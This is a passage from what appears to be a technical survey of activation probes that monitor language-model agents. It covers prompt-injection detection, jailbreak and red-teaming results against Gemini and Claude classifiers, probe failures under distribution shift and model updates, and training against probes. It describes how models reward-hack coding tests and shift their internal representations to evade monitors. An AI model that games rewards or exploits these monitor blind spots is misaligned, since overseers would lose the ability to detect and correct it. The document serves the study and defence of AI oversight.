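In the case described, the harm probe correctly detects a harmful request and the refusal probe correctly predicts a refusal. Their scores are the same as in the first row, where nothing went wrong, so only the action probe distinguishes the first two rows. If the operator treats a predicted refusal as a sign that the agent is safe, the system will let the call through. An alarm for harmful requests without a predicted refusal would go off only in the third row.

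A fixed rule could also stop this call, because the private fields are visible in it and the system could check them against the employee's permissions before the call reaches the database. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls this way reduced leaks of private data in all six models they tested, although the models attempted the calls just as often.

### Probes on the action itself

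An action probe needs labels that record what the agent did. *PRISM* (2026) describes a linear probe for models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, trained on the last token of the input to predict whether the response will contain an unsafe tool call. The probe worked best at layers between just over halfway and about four-fifths of the way through the models. *Beyond the Black Box* proposes running two probes before each action, one to predict whether the task needs a tool and one to predict how risky the next call is. The system then allows the call, sends it for review or blocks it.

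A probe trained on an agent's actions can still learn a shortcut if the examples allow one. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied prompt injection in an office-work part of AgentDojo. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, obeyed the hidden instruction in 141 cases and ignored it in 99. Another 40 cases contained no injection. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest. It flagged all 141 before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 in which the agent ignored the instruction. The probe had mostly learned to detect the injection. Within the injected cases, its AUROC for predicting whether the agent would obey was only 0.67.

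Sinha then trained a probe on the injected cases alone, so that it could not score well just by detecting an injection. The AUROC rose to 0.85, and similar probes reached 0.90 on Mistral-7B and 0.91 on OLMo-2-7B. For harmful requests, it should likewise help to contrast those the agent acted on with those it did not. Contrasting harmful requests that led to a call with harmless ones will probably produce another harm probe. The examples should also vary what the user wants done with the same material. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments, replacing the requested operation with a neutral one changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8.

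A classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the visible text matched the AUROC of Sinha's probe, 0.85. Reading activations therefore gave no clear advantage in predicting the action in this test. Asking Qwen to forecast its own behaviour worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.62. Once the tool call was visible, a rule that looked up the tool's name caught every unsafe case, because Sinha had defined "unsafe" by the tool's name.

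A refusal probe predicts fairly reliably whether a model will decline a request in words, which is what researchers have trained it to do. A developer can use it to find harmless requests that a chatbot refuses. But a predicted refusal does not guarantee that an agent won't call its tools. Where a rule can describe the forbidden call, the operator should check each call against that rule before it runs. An action probe is needed where no simple rule would work, such as when the same "delete" command is right in one task and disastrous in another, or where the operator wants a warning before the agent has written the call.

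An agent can also do harm through the text it writes, so an action probe can't replace monitoring of the text. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests. Judged by tool calls alone, it would have looked like the safest of the seven models, but it gave a harmful answer from memory on 65% of the requests where it made no call.

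## Do probes hold up when the traffic changes?

A developer has to train a probe before knowing all the inputs the agent will receive. Contexts grow as the agent works, customers connect new tools, and the developer may replace the model while keeping the same probe and threshold. A distribution shift is a difference between a probe's training data and the data it processes in use.

A shift in traffic may stop the probe from scoring harmful cases above harmless ones, which lowers its AUROC. Or it may move all the scores together, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the threshold too strict or too lenient. Thresholds can fail even without an obvious shift. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the false alarm rate was twice what was allowed, although the agent and the benchmark stayed the same.

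### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. These can closely resemble legitimate prompts, such as a question about how a past breach happened. The researchers trained the probes on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. They also set the thresholds on short prompts.

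The long test prompts combined short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An agent's context can also become very long. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 were discarded because the same requests appeared in the training data.

How well a probe copes with such prompts depends on how it combines its token scores. If xⱼ is the activation at token j and the prompt has n tokens, the mean linear probe computes

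score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 50-token prompt, the mean score is (20 × 5 − 30)/50 = 1.4. In a 100,000-token prompt, it is (20 × 5 − 99,980)/100,000, or about −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the short prompt and misses the long one, although both contain the same request.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. The probe then computes

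score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

The sum over h covers several "heads", each with its own learned vectors q and v. Within a head, v·yⱼ is the token's score and exp(q·yⱼ) is its weight. If a single head gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50-token prompt scores about 4.9, but the 100,000-token prompt still scores about −0.9. The long prompt's score would rise above zero only if each harmful token had about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

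The MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking only the highest token score in each head:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

With one head, both example prompts score 5. But every additional harmless token adds another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

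A rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. For one head, with αⱼ as the token's weight and sⱼ as its score, this is

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ], where j runs from t − 9 to t

With equal weights, one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 average −0.4, while ten consecutive harmful tokens at +5 average 5. Many isolated errors therefore don't trigger the probe, but it still detects a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for their further experiments. The table compares it with the other designs.

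| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

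The mean and attention probes both work on short attacks but miss nearly all the long ones. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although they write that it raises too many alarms on long prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads, which takes maxima instead, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

The last row of the table shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data includes them, but this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Activations take up a lot of memory. With 8,192 entries per token, as in Llama-3.3-70B, and two bytes per entry, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt would fill about 16 gigabytes. The rolling-window probe gets similar results without the extra training cost.

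Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a more elaborate probe that also takes maxima and misses 4.76% of long attacks. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so this probe is weaker evidence that short training data is enough.

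The plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-window version on public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, but it was not the best design for long prompts. A developer who compares designs only on data like the training set could therefore choose a probe that misses most attacks in long contexts.

### Conversations, jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

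Kramár and colleagues tested three other changes. The first was multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. The second was existing jailbreaks, which are publicly known, applied to their short test attacks. In the third, adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks to make them harder to detect, and a separate check confirmed that Gemini's responses were still harmful. The next table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed, and its last column gives the weighted error over all the tests.

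| Monitor | Multi-turn | Existing jailbreaks | Adaptive red teaming | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Rolling window in training, MultiMax in use | 22.01% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
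| Rolling window (selected) | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |

The selected probe misses about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. But the task is also hard for language models that read the whole conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 19.67% of harmless conversations about security.

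Surprisingly, the selected probe missed only 2.41% of existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.58% of ordinary short attacks, perhaps because the wording of a jailbreak is itself suspicious. The mean linear probe missed 70% of existing jailbreaks, so resistance to them depends on the probe's design. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Flash.

A low miss rate can also come from flagging too much. One older design applies a linear probe and takes the highest value of a running average. It missed 5.41% of multi-turn attacks and 14.15% of the rewritten ones, rates that look better than those of every monitor in the table. But it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and 14% of ordinary long prompts.

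The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe with MultiMax has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro, so the results don't support Kramár and colleagues' claim that it outperforms all the language models. Under an earlier weighting, in which missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the selected probe did have a lower error, at 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The ranking therefore depends on how a developer weighs misses against false alarms.

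The small differences at the top of the table are also uncertain. The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they resampled these runs, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe about half the time, but both beat the mean linear probe every time. This clearly favours the new designs over a simple average, but it's unclear which of them is best. The error bars for probes reflect random variation between training runs, while those for language models reflect the size of the test set, so the two are hard to compare.

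A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. By the cost formula for cascades, the cascade therefore costs roughly a twelfth to a thirty-third as much as using Flash on every prompt. The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the researchers chose the best point on the cost curve using test results and most of the error bars overlap.

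A cascade can't correct a probe's confident mistakes. In the worked example, the mean probe gives the long attack almost the same score as a harmless prompt, so the cascade would clear the attack without sending it to Flash.

### Unfamiliar attacks and an added instruction

A probe may also fail on attacks that come from a different source than its training examples, even if they are not longer. *Prompted to Discriminate* cites an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers for malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) when tested on a dataset left out of their training. The paper tests a simple remedy. A short instruction added after the user's message asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that instruction.

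The system discards the instruction before the model replies, so the user's answer doesn't change. The model has already processed the user's message, so it only has to process the additional 29 tokens. The study used 13 benchmarks and three open models, and always tested the probe on a benchmark left out of its training. On the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B.

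The instruction helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the weakest probes improved most. On Llama, the AUROC rose from 81 to 91 on HarmBench and from 80 to 90 on another benchmark. Qwen's probes already scored around 95, so they had less room to improve.

Asking the model to sort the input into "A" or "B", without explaining either, worked about as well as asking it to choose "malicious" or "benign", although the real category names improved detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Telling the model only to read the message carefully did little to raise the average score and lowered Llama's score on one benchmark from 83 to 63. Asking for a classification probably helps because it makes the model represent different kinds of attack along more similar directions, which a linear probe can then use.

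The instruction also improved probes that combine many tokens, including attention and MultiMax probes, by about 0.4 to 4.5 points on average. But the best wording varied with the probe, and all the benchmarks use chat prompts. A developer would have to test the method on an agent's long contexts and still set a new threshold.

### From one set of tools to another

*Beyond the Black Box* studies a setting closer to an agent's work. It trains two probes, one for tool need and one for risk (low, medium or high), on Nemotron, a collection of tool-use records. It tests them without adjustment on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which presents tasks and tools in a different format.

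The tool-need probe's agreement rates can't show that its signal carried over to BFCL. The probe agreed with the correct labels on 88% of BFCL steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 78% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 75% and 71% on Nemotron, but the two datasets contain different shares of steps that need a tool. On BFCL, Gemma itself called a tool at almost every step, whether it needed one or not, and was right 87.6% of the time, so about 88% of the steps must have needed a tool. A monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have agreed with the labels as often as the GPT-OSS probe did, and more often than the Gemma probe.

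The risk probe was much less accurate on the new dataset. The version that uses features from a trained dictionary fell from 90% to 47% accuracy on GPT-OSS and from 89% to 44% on Gemma. The version that uses raw activations started higher but also fell, from 94% to 52% on GPT-OSS and from 96% to 53% on Gemma.

The drop looks larger than it is because the original figures made the probes look better than they were. On Nemotron, 89% of the tool calls in the GPT-OSS test were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been almost as accurate as the dictionary-based probe. The labels are also crude, because the researchers assigned risk levels from the tools' names, then used rough rules to map BFCL's tools onto the same three levels.

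In one published example, however, the probe rated all five steps of a stock-trading task high-risk, including looking up an order and reading account information. It may have learned to associate risk with a subject such as finance rather than with what a tool call would change. An operator using this probe would receive alarms throughout an ordinary trading task. The study doesn't test a remedy, though training on examples from the new tools is an obvious one to try.

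### Text that another model wrote

Developers often train a probe on text that the monitored model did not write, because they can produce many labeled examples quickly. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, used examples written by GPT-4o. Using text from another source is less of a concern for the Gemini probes, which monitor what users send, than for a probe that reads an agent's own words and commands.

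The rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that a model's activations while it writes can contain traces of what it plans to write next. Those traces may differ or be absent when the model reads text written by someone else. A deception probe trained on prewritten lies could therefore learn to recognize when a model is reading a lie but fail to detect when it is writing one.

The evidence doesn't yet show how often this happens. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding a few examples from the target datasets, but those examples also differed in subject and style, so we can't conclude that authorship caused the gain. A direct test would give the monitored model and another model the same tasks, train one probe on each model's answers, and test both probes on new answers from the monitored model.

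### Batch size and numerical precision

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text on different equipment or under a different load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions.

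Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The batch sizes were 4, 8 and 16, and the three number formats included bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that rounds heavily. When the probes read the last token of a prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed between configurations. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

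The results were less stable when the probes read text that the model was generating, because a rounding difference can change which word the model picks. In bfloat16, changing the batch size led the model to generate a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. At that point, the probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text differed but in only 0.15% of cases where it stayed the same, so almost all of the instability came from the change in the text.

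These changes make an alarm harder to reproduce, but most are not probe errors, because a different command may well warrant a different score. To reproduce an alarm, an investigator should feed the recorded text back through the model instead of generating it again. Khatri recommends either this or serving software whose results don't depend on batch size.

The tests used only small batches and covered sentiment and spam detection, which are easier than most safety tasks. For the two larger models, some comparisons changed the processor and the precision together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hardware. One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B produced activations too large for the float16 format, and most of the values came out as "not a number". A monitor should treat a missing score as a fault and not as a low score.

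### Probes left in place after a model update

Deliberate changes to the model can do much more damage to probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models without updating the probes. Some changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

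Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for LoRA fine-tuning and 54% for fine-tuning an already quantized model. In about 14% of the fine-tuning cases, the AUROC ended below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between quantization and fine-tuning. Standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. On the 7-billion-parameter version, they lost 8.1 points after a LoRA update with just 256 examples.

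The damage depends on what the probe detects. Across all updates, Duan found a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the probe labeled "refusal-compliance". That probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound dangerous, so its stability doesn't show that a probe can still predict an updated model's refusals.

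Detection at strict thresholds can also drop sharply even when AUROC changes little. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but lay along a different direction. Duan therefore tried to repair the old probes without retraining them or labeling data, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and using the pairs of activations to fit a correction between them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard for success was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

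A probe can also become unusable even if its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and then applied 16 public model updates, which gave 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons and two of the other nine, and fell by half or more in another of the second nine. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, and none of these probes needed repair by Duan's criteria.

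The operator can correct this by keeping the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, running them through the updated model and setting the threshold again. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. By Gao's rule, a 1% limit requires at least 299 of these prompts. The prompts must also still resemble the traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting the threshold failed when the prompts did not resemble the traffic.

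Operators still need to reset the threshold after correcting the activations. When Shire and Kim tried the correction, the probes kept their AUROC, but with one form of it the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. If the update has damaged the ranking, an operator should therefore restore it before resetting the threshold.

### Which changes do the most damage

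The studies use different measures, so any ranking is approximate. This ranking puts changes that make a probe miss attacks or misjudge most of an agent's actions above changes that mainly affect its threshold.

| Change | Damage | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Short to long prompts | Misses by the mean probe rise from 14% to 99% | Yes: rolling-window probes or training on long prompts |
| New tools and task format | Accuracy of risk ratings falls from about 90% to about 45% | None |
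| Single prompts to conversations | Misses by the selected probe rise from 9% to 26% | None that closes the gap |
| Fine-tuned or new model version | False alarms rise to as much as 15 times the target; AUROC often falls by 0.05 or more | Yes: correct the activations, then reset the threshold |
| Unfamiliar attack datasets | AUROC falls by 8 to 16 points | Partial: an added instruction, which recovers up to about 4 points |
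| Quantization | AUROC falls by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases | Seldom needed |
| Batch size and precision | 0.08% of verdicts on prompts change | Yes: replay the exact text |

The second-place ranking is the least certain because faulty risk labels may explain part of the drop. Training on text written by another model is not in the table because nobody has measured its effect separately.

For an agent, the first three changes often come together. A long task fills the context, spreads over many messages and may involve tools that were missing from the probe's training data. Using a rolling window to handle long prompts also makes the right threshold depend on length, because a longer harmless task has more chances to produce a high score. An operator should therefore set the threshold using harmless tasks as long as those the agent will handle.

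## Do probes hold up against attackers and under training?

Most changes in an agent's traffic are unrelated to its monitor, but attackers look for whatever the monitor misses. Training can also unintentionally push a model toward the same gaps.

### Prompts, weights and training

A linear probe's score depends on the text x, the model's weights θ, and the probe's own vector w and constant b:

score = w·f(x; θ) + b

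Here f is the computation that turns the text x into an activation. Someone who uses a model through its developer's website can only change x. They see whether the system answers or refuses, but not the score. The operator can log their attempts and close their account. To succeed, they need a text that scores below the threshold and still gets a useful answer.

Someone who has the model's weights can compute f exactly, so they don't need trial and error. They can also run the model without any monitor, so a runtime probe protects a model only while its operator controls the computers it runs on.

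Training changes θ, so the same text can produce a different activation. In the example from the first section, harmful prompts averaged (4, 1, 3), harmless ones averaged (0, 1, 0), and the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) gave these averages scores of 5 and 0. Suppose training moves the harmful average to (0, 6, 0). The old probe now scores both averages at 0, although they still differ by 5 in the second entry, which later layers can use.

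Developers usually test robustness by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the red-teamers can only write prompts, a good result means that a bad x is hard to find by trial and error while θ and w stay fixed. It is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who can compute f, and no evidence about weaknesses that later training creates.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

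In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a large test of a probe against people who could only write prompts. Their system defends Claude models against universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. At each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from all the model's layers. They estimate that reading every layer of an open 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, far fewer than running a language model takes.

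The probe scores an answer as the model writes it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score at that token. If the opening scores −2 and a later passage scores 3, the weights are about 0.14 and 20.1, so the later passage gets 99% of the weight. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that stops an answer at the first alarm. They also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token has less effect.

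They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to extract weapons information, all from people whose attempts had never been used to train the classifiers. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

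The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so it could refuse chemists and biologists more often even if the refusal rates on general conversation are equal. The test also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so it did not cover the long contexts on which the Gemini probes performed badly.

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations. The probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. The system then combines the two scores:

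final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The table compares it with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute is relative to the previous-generation system.

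| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system needs about an eighth of the compute of the cascade without a probe and a fortieth of that of the single classifier. Cunningham and colleagues stress that it refuses less traffic than the first version of the system, for which an earlier paper reported a rate of 0.38%, but both of the newer designs without a probe refused less than the production system.

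Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, with bounties of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. This is a good result, but the counts are too small to rank the systems. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding at most one. Even at the previous generation's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These figures treat all attempts as comparable, but Anthropic changed the bounties and half of the questions between the second and third systems.

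The result also depends on who is attacking. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The red-teaming still supports the claim that a developer can use a probe for most of the work a language model would otherwise do without making the system noticeably easier to jailbreak.

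### Why different errors help

Two monitors that miss the same attacks are hardly better than one. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they make identical errors, 10% still do.

Averaging the scores can correct false alarms as well as misses. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. An attack that scores −1 on the probe and 4 on the classifier gets 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 4 = 1.25, so the system refuses it even though the probe alone would not have. A harmless question that scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier gets −0.7, so the system answers it. Averaging does not help when both monitors make the same mistake.

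On the recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the combination weights on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well, so this choice probably matters little. A larger concern is that the people who wrote the attacks may have been trying to get past text classifiers, which would make the probe look stronger than it would against people trying to get past a probe.

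As in any cascade, an attack that the first monitor clears never reaches the second. Anthropic's probe therefore escalates about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses. To avoid the second stage, an attack must score lower than the most suspicious 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

### Early claims about robustness

A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, claimed that probes were more robust to attack than text classifiers at every level of attacker access, and that the two made uncorrelated errors. Anthropic's results support a weaker version of the second claim, that the errors differ enough to make the two useful together.

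Later tests of the first claim gave mixed results even when attackers could only write prompts. Anthropic's probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Researchers with access to a model's internals have defeated activation monitors, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges. The claim about every level of access therefore no longer holds.

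The prompt-only results apply to an agent on a developer's own servers as long as the weights stay secret. But Anthropic tested with questions about weapons, so its figures don't measure how well a probe would catch a prompt injection or an agent's own misconduct.

### Penalising a model when the probe fires

A developer can also use a probe for cheating during training, by taking away reward whenever the probe fires. This can make the model more honest, or it can teach the model to cheat in ways the probe misses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that two studies, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier one by Cundy and Gleave, found that the outcome depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the regularisation, which limits how far training moves the model from its starting point.

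*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined these conditions by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it get full marks without solving them. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 when the monitor flagged it.

Consider a monitor that is right 90% of the time. On average, cheating earns

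3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

and an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honest work pays better. But suppose the model finds a way of cheating that the monitor catches only 60% of the time. Cheating then earns 1.7, and training will favour it.

With a real probe, most of the ten runs ended with the model cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The simulated monitors worked at least as well as the real ones, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. A high detection rate in an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that a probe will keep working when it is part of the reward.

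To see how the probe failed, Wong and colleagues also passed the trained model's answers through the original model. The text is the same in both cases, so if the probe scores an answer 0.2 on the trained model's activations and 0.5 on the original's, training must have changed how the model represents it. In the probe runs, the models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. The activations shifted later, once cheating was common. Wong and colleagues consider this shift the more worrying failure, because other interpretability tools may stop working without any sign in the model's answers. They note that *The Obfuscation Atlas* had not found ordinary reward penalties sufficient to cause it.

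The shift can happen even when the model behaves well. Wong and colleagues trained a better probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. It suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the activations moved away from the probe about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. A developer who saw only the good behaviour might keep using this probe to monitor the finished model, even though it had become less reliable.

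Small penalties failed to stop the cheating. Larger ones suppressed it more often but increased the training pressure to evade the probe, and with the strongest version, 40% of runs ended with the model giving wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training worked better. This didn't shift the activations, probably because a dropped answer provides no training signal about the probe. However, the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe missed from the start.

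Easier problems also made cheating less likely, as expected from the reward calculation, because a model that solves more problems honestly has less to gain from cheating. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

In two other tasks, Wong and colleagues then combined all three changes, using a more sensitive threshold, setting easier problems and dropping flagged answers. In medical conversations, where the reward favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this reduced such agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded invented details in biographies, the improvement was only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

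### Updating the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a way to keep a probe useful while the model changes. The method adjusts the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score, and a second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless tasks. After each adjustment, the researchers run labeled examples through the changed model and update the probe.

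With a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probe during training reduced those answers substantially. It also improved results on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, with no loss of general ability. In the worked example, an updated probe would follow the harmful average to the second entry. Moving the activation again would evade the probe only until the next update, so changing the behaviour is probably the more stable solution.

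New probes could still detect both properties after training. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an operator's old probe would still work. The harmfulness results also come from answers in an existing dataset, so the probes may do worse on text the models write themselves.

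The method would make a refusal probe almost useless. In the versions the researchers selected, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often produced broken text or treated the request as innocent, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. An operator couldn't use a low refusal score to judge whether an answer was harmful. An agent that reinterpreted a request this way could also issue an unwanted command.

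The models trained with updated probes avoided harm but rarely refused, so a standard weight edit that disables refusal had little effect on them. The edit changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while it raised the ordinary Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But this doesn't show that the probe-trained models would resist an attacker who set out to undo their particular training.

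### Keeping a monitor out of the reward

Many developers would rather avoid the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training. Its alarms may stop an agent or start an investigation, but they don't affect the reward. If this monitor fires less often after training, that is some evidence that the behaviour improved, whereas the same drop in a monitor that was part of the reward could mean that the model had learned to evade it. OpenAI advises against strong training pressure on the chain of thought for the same reason.

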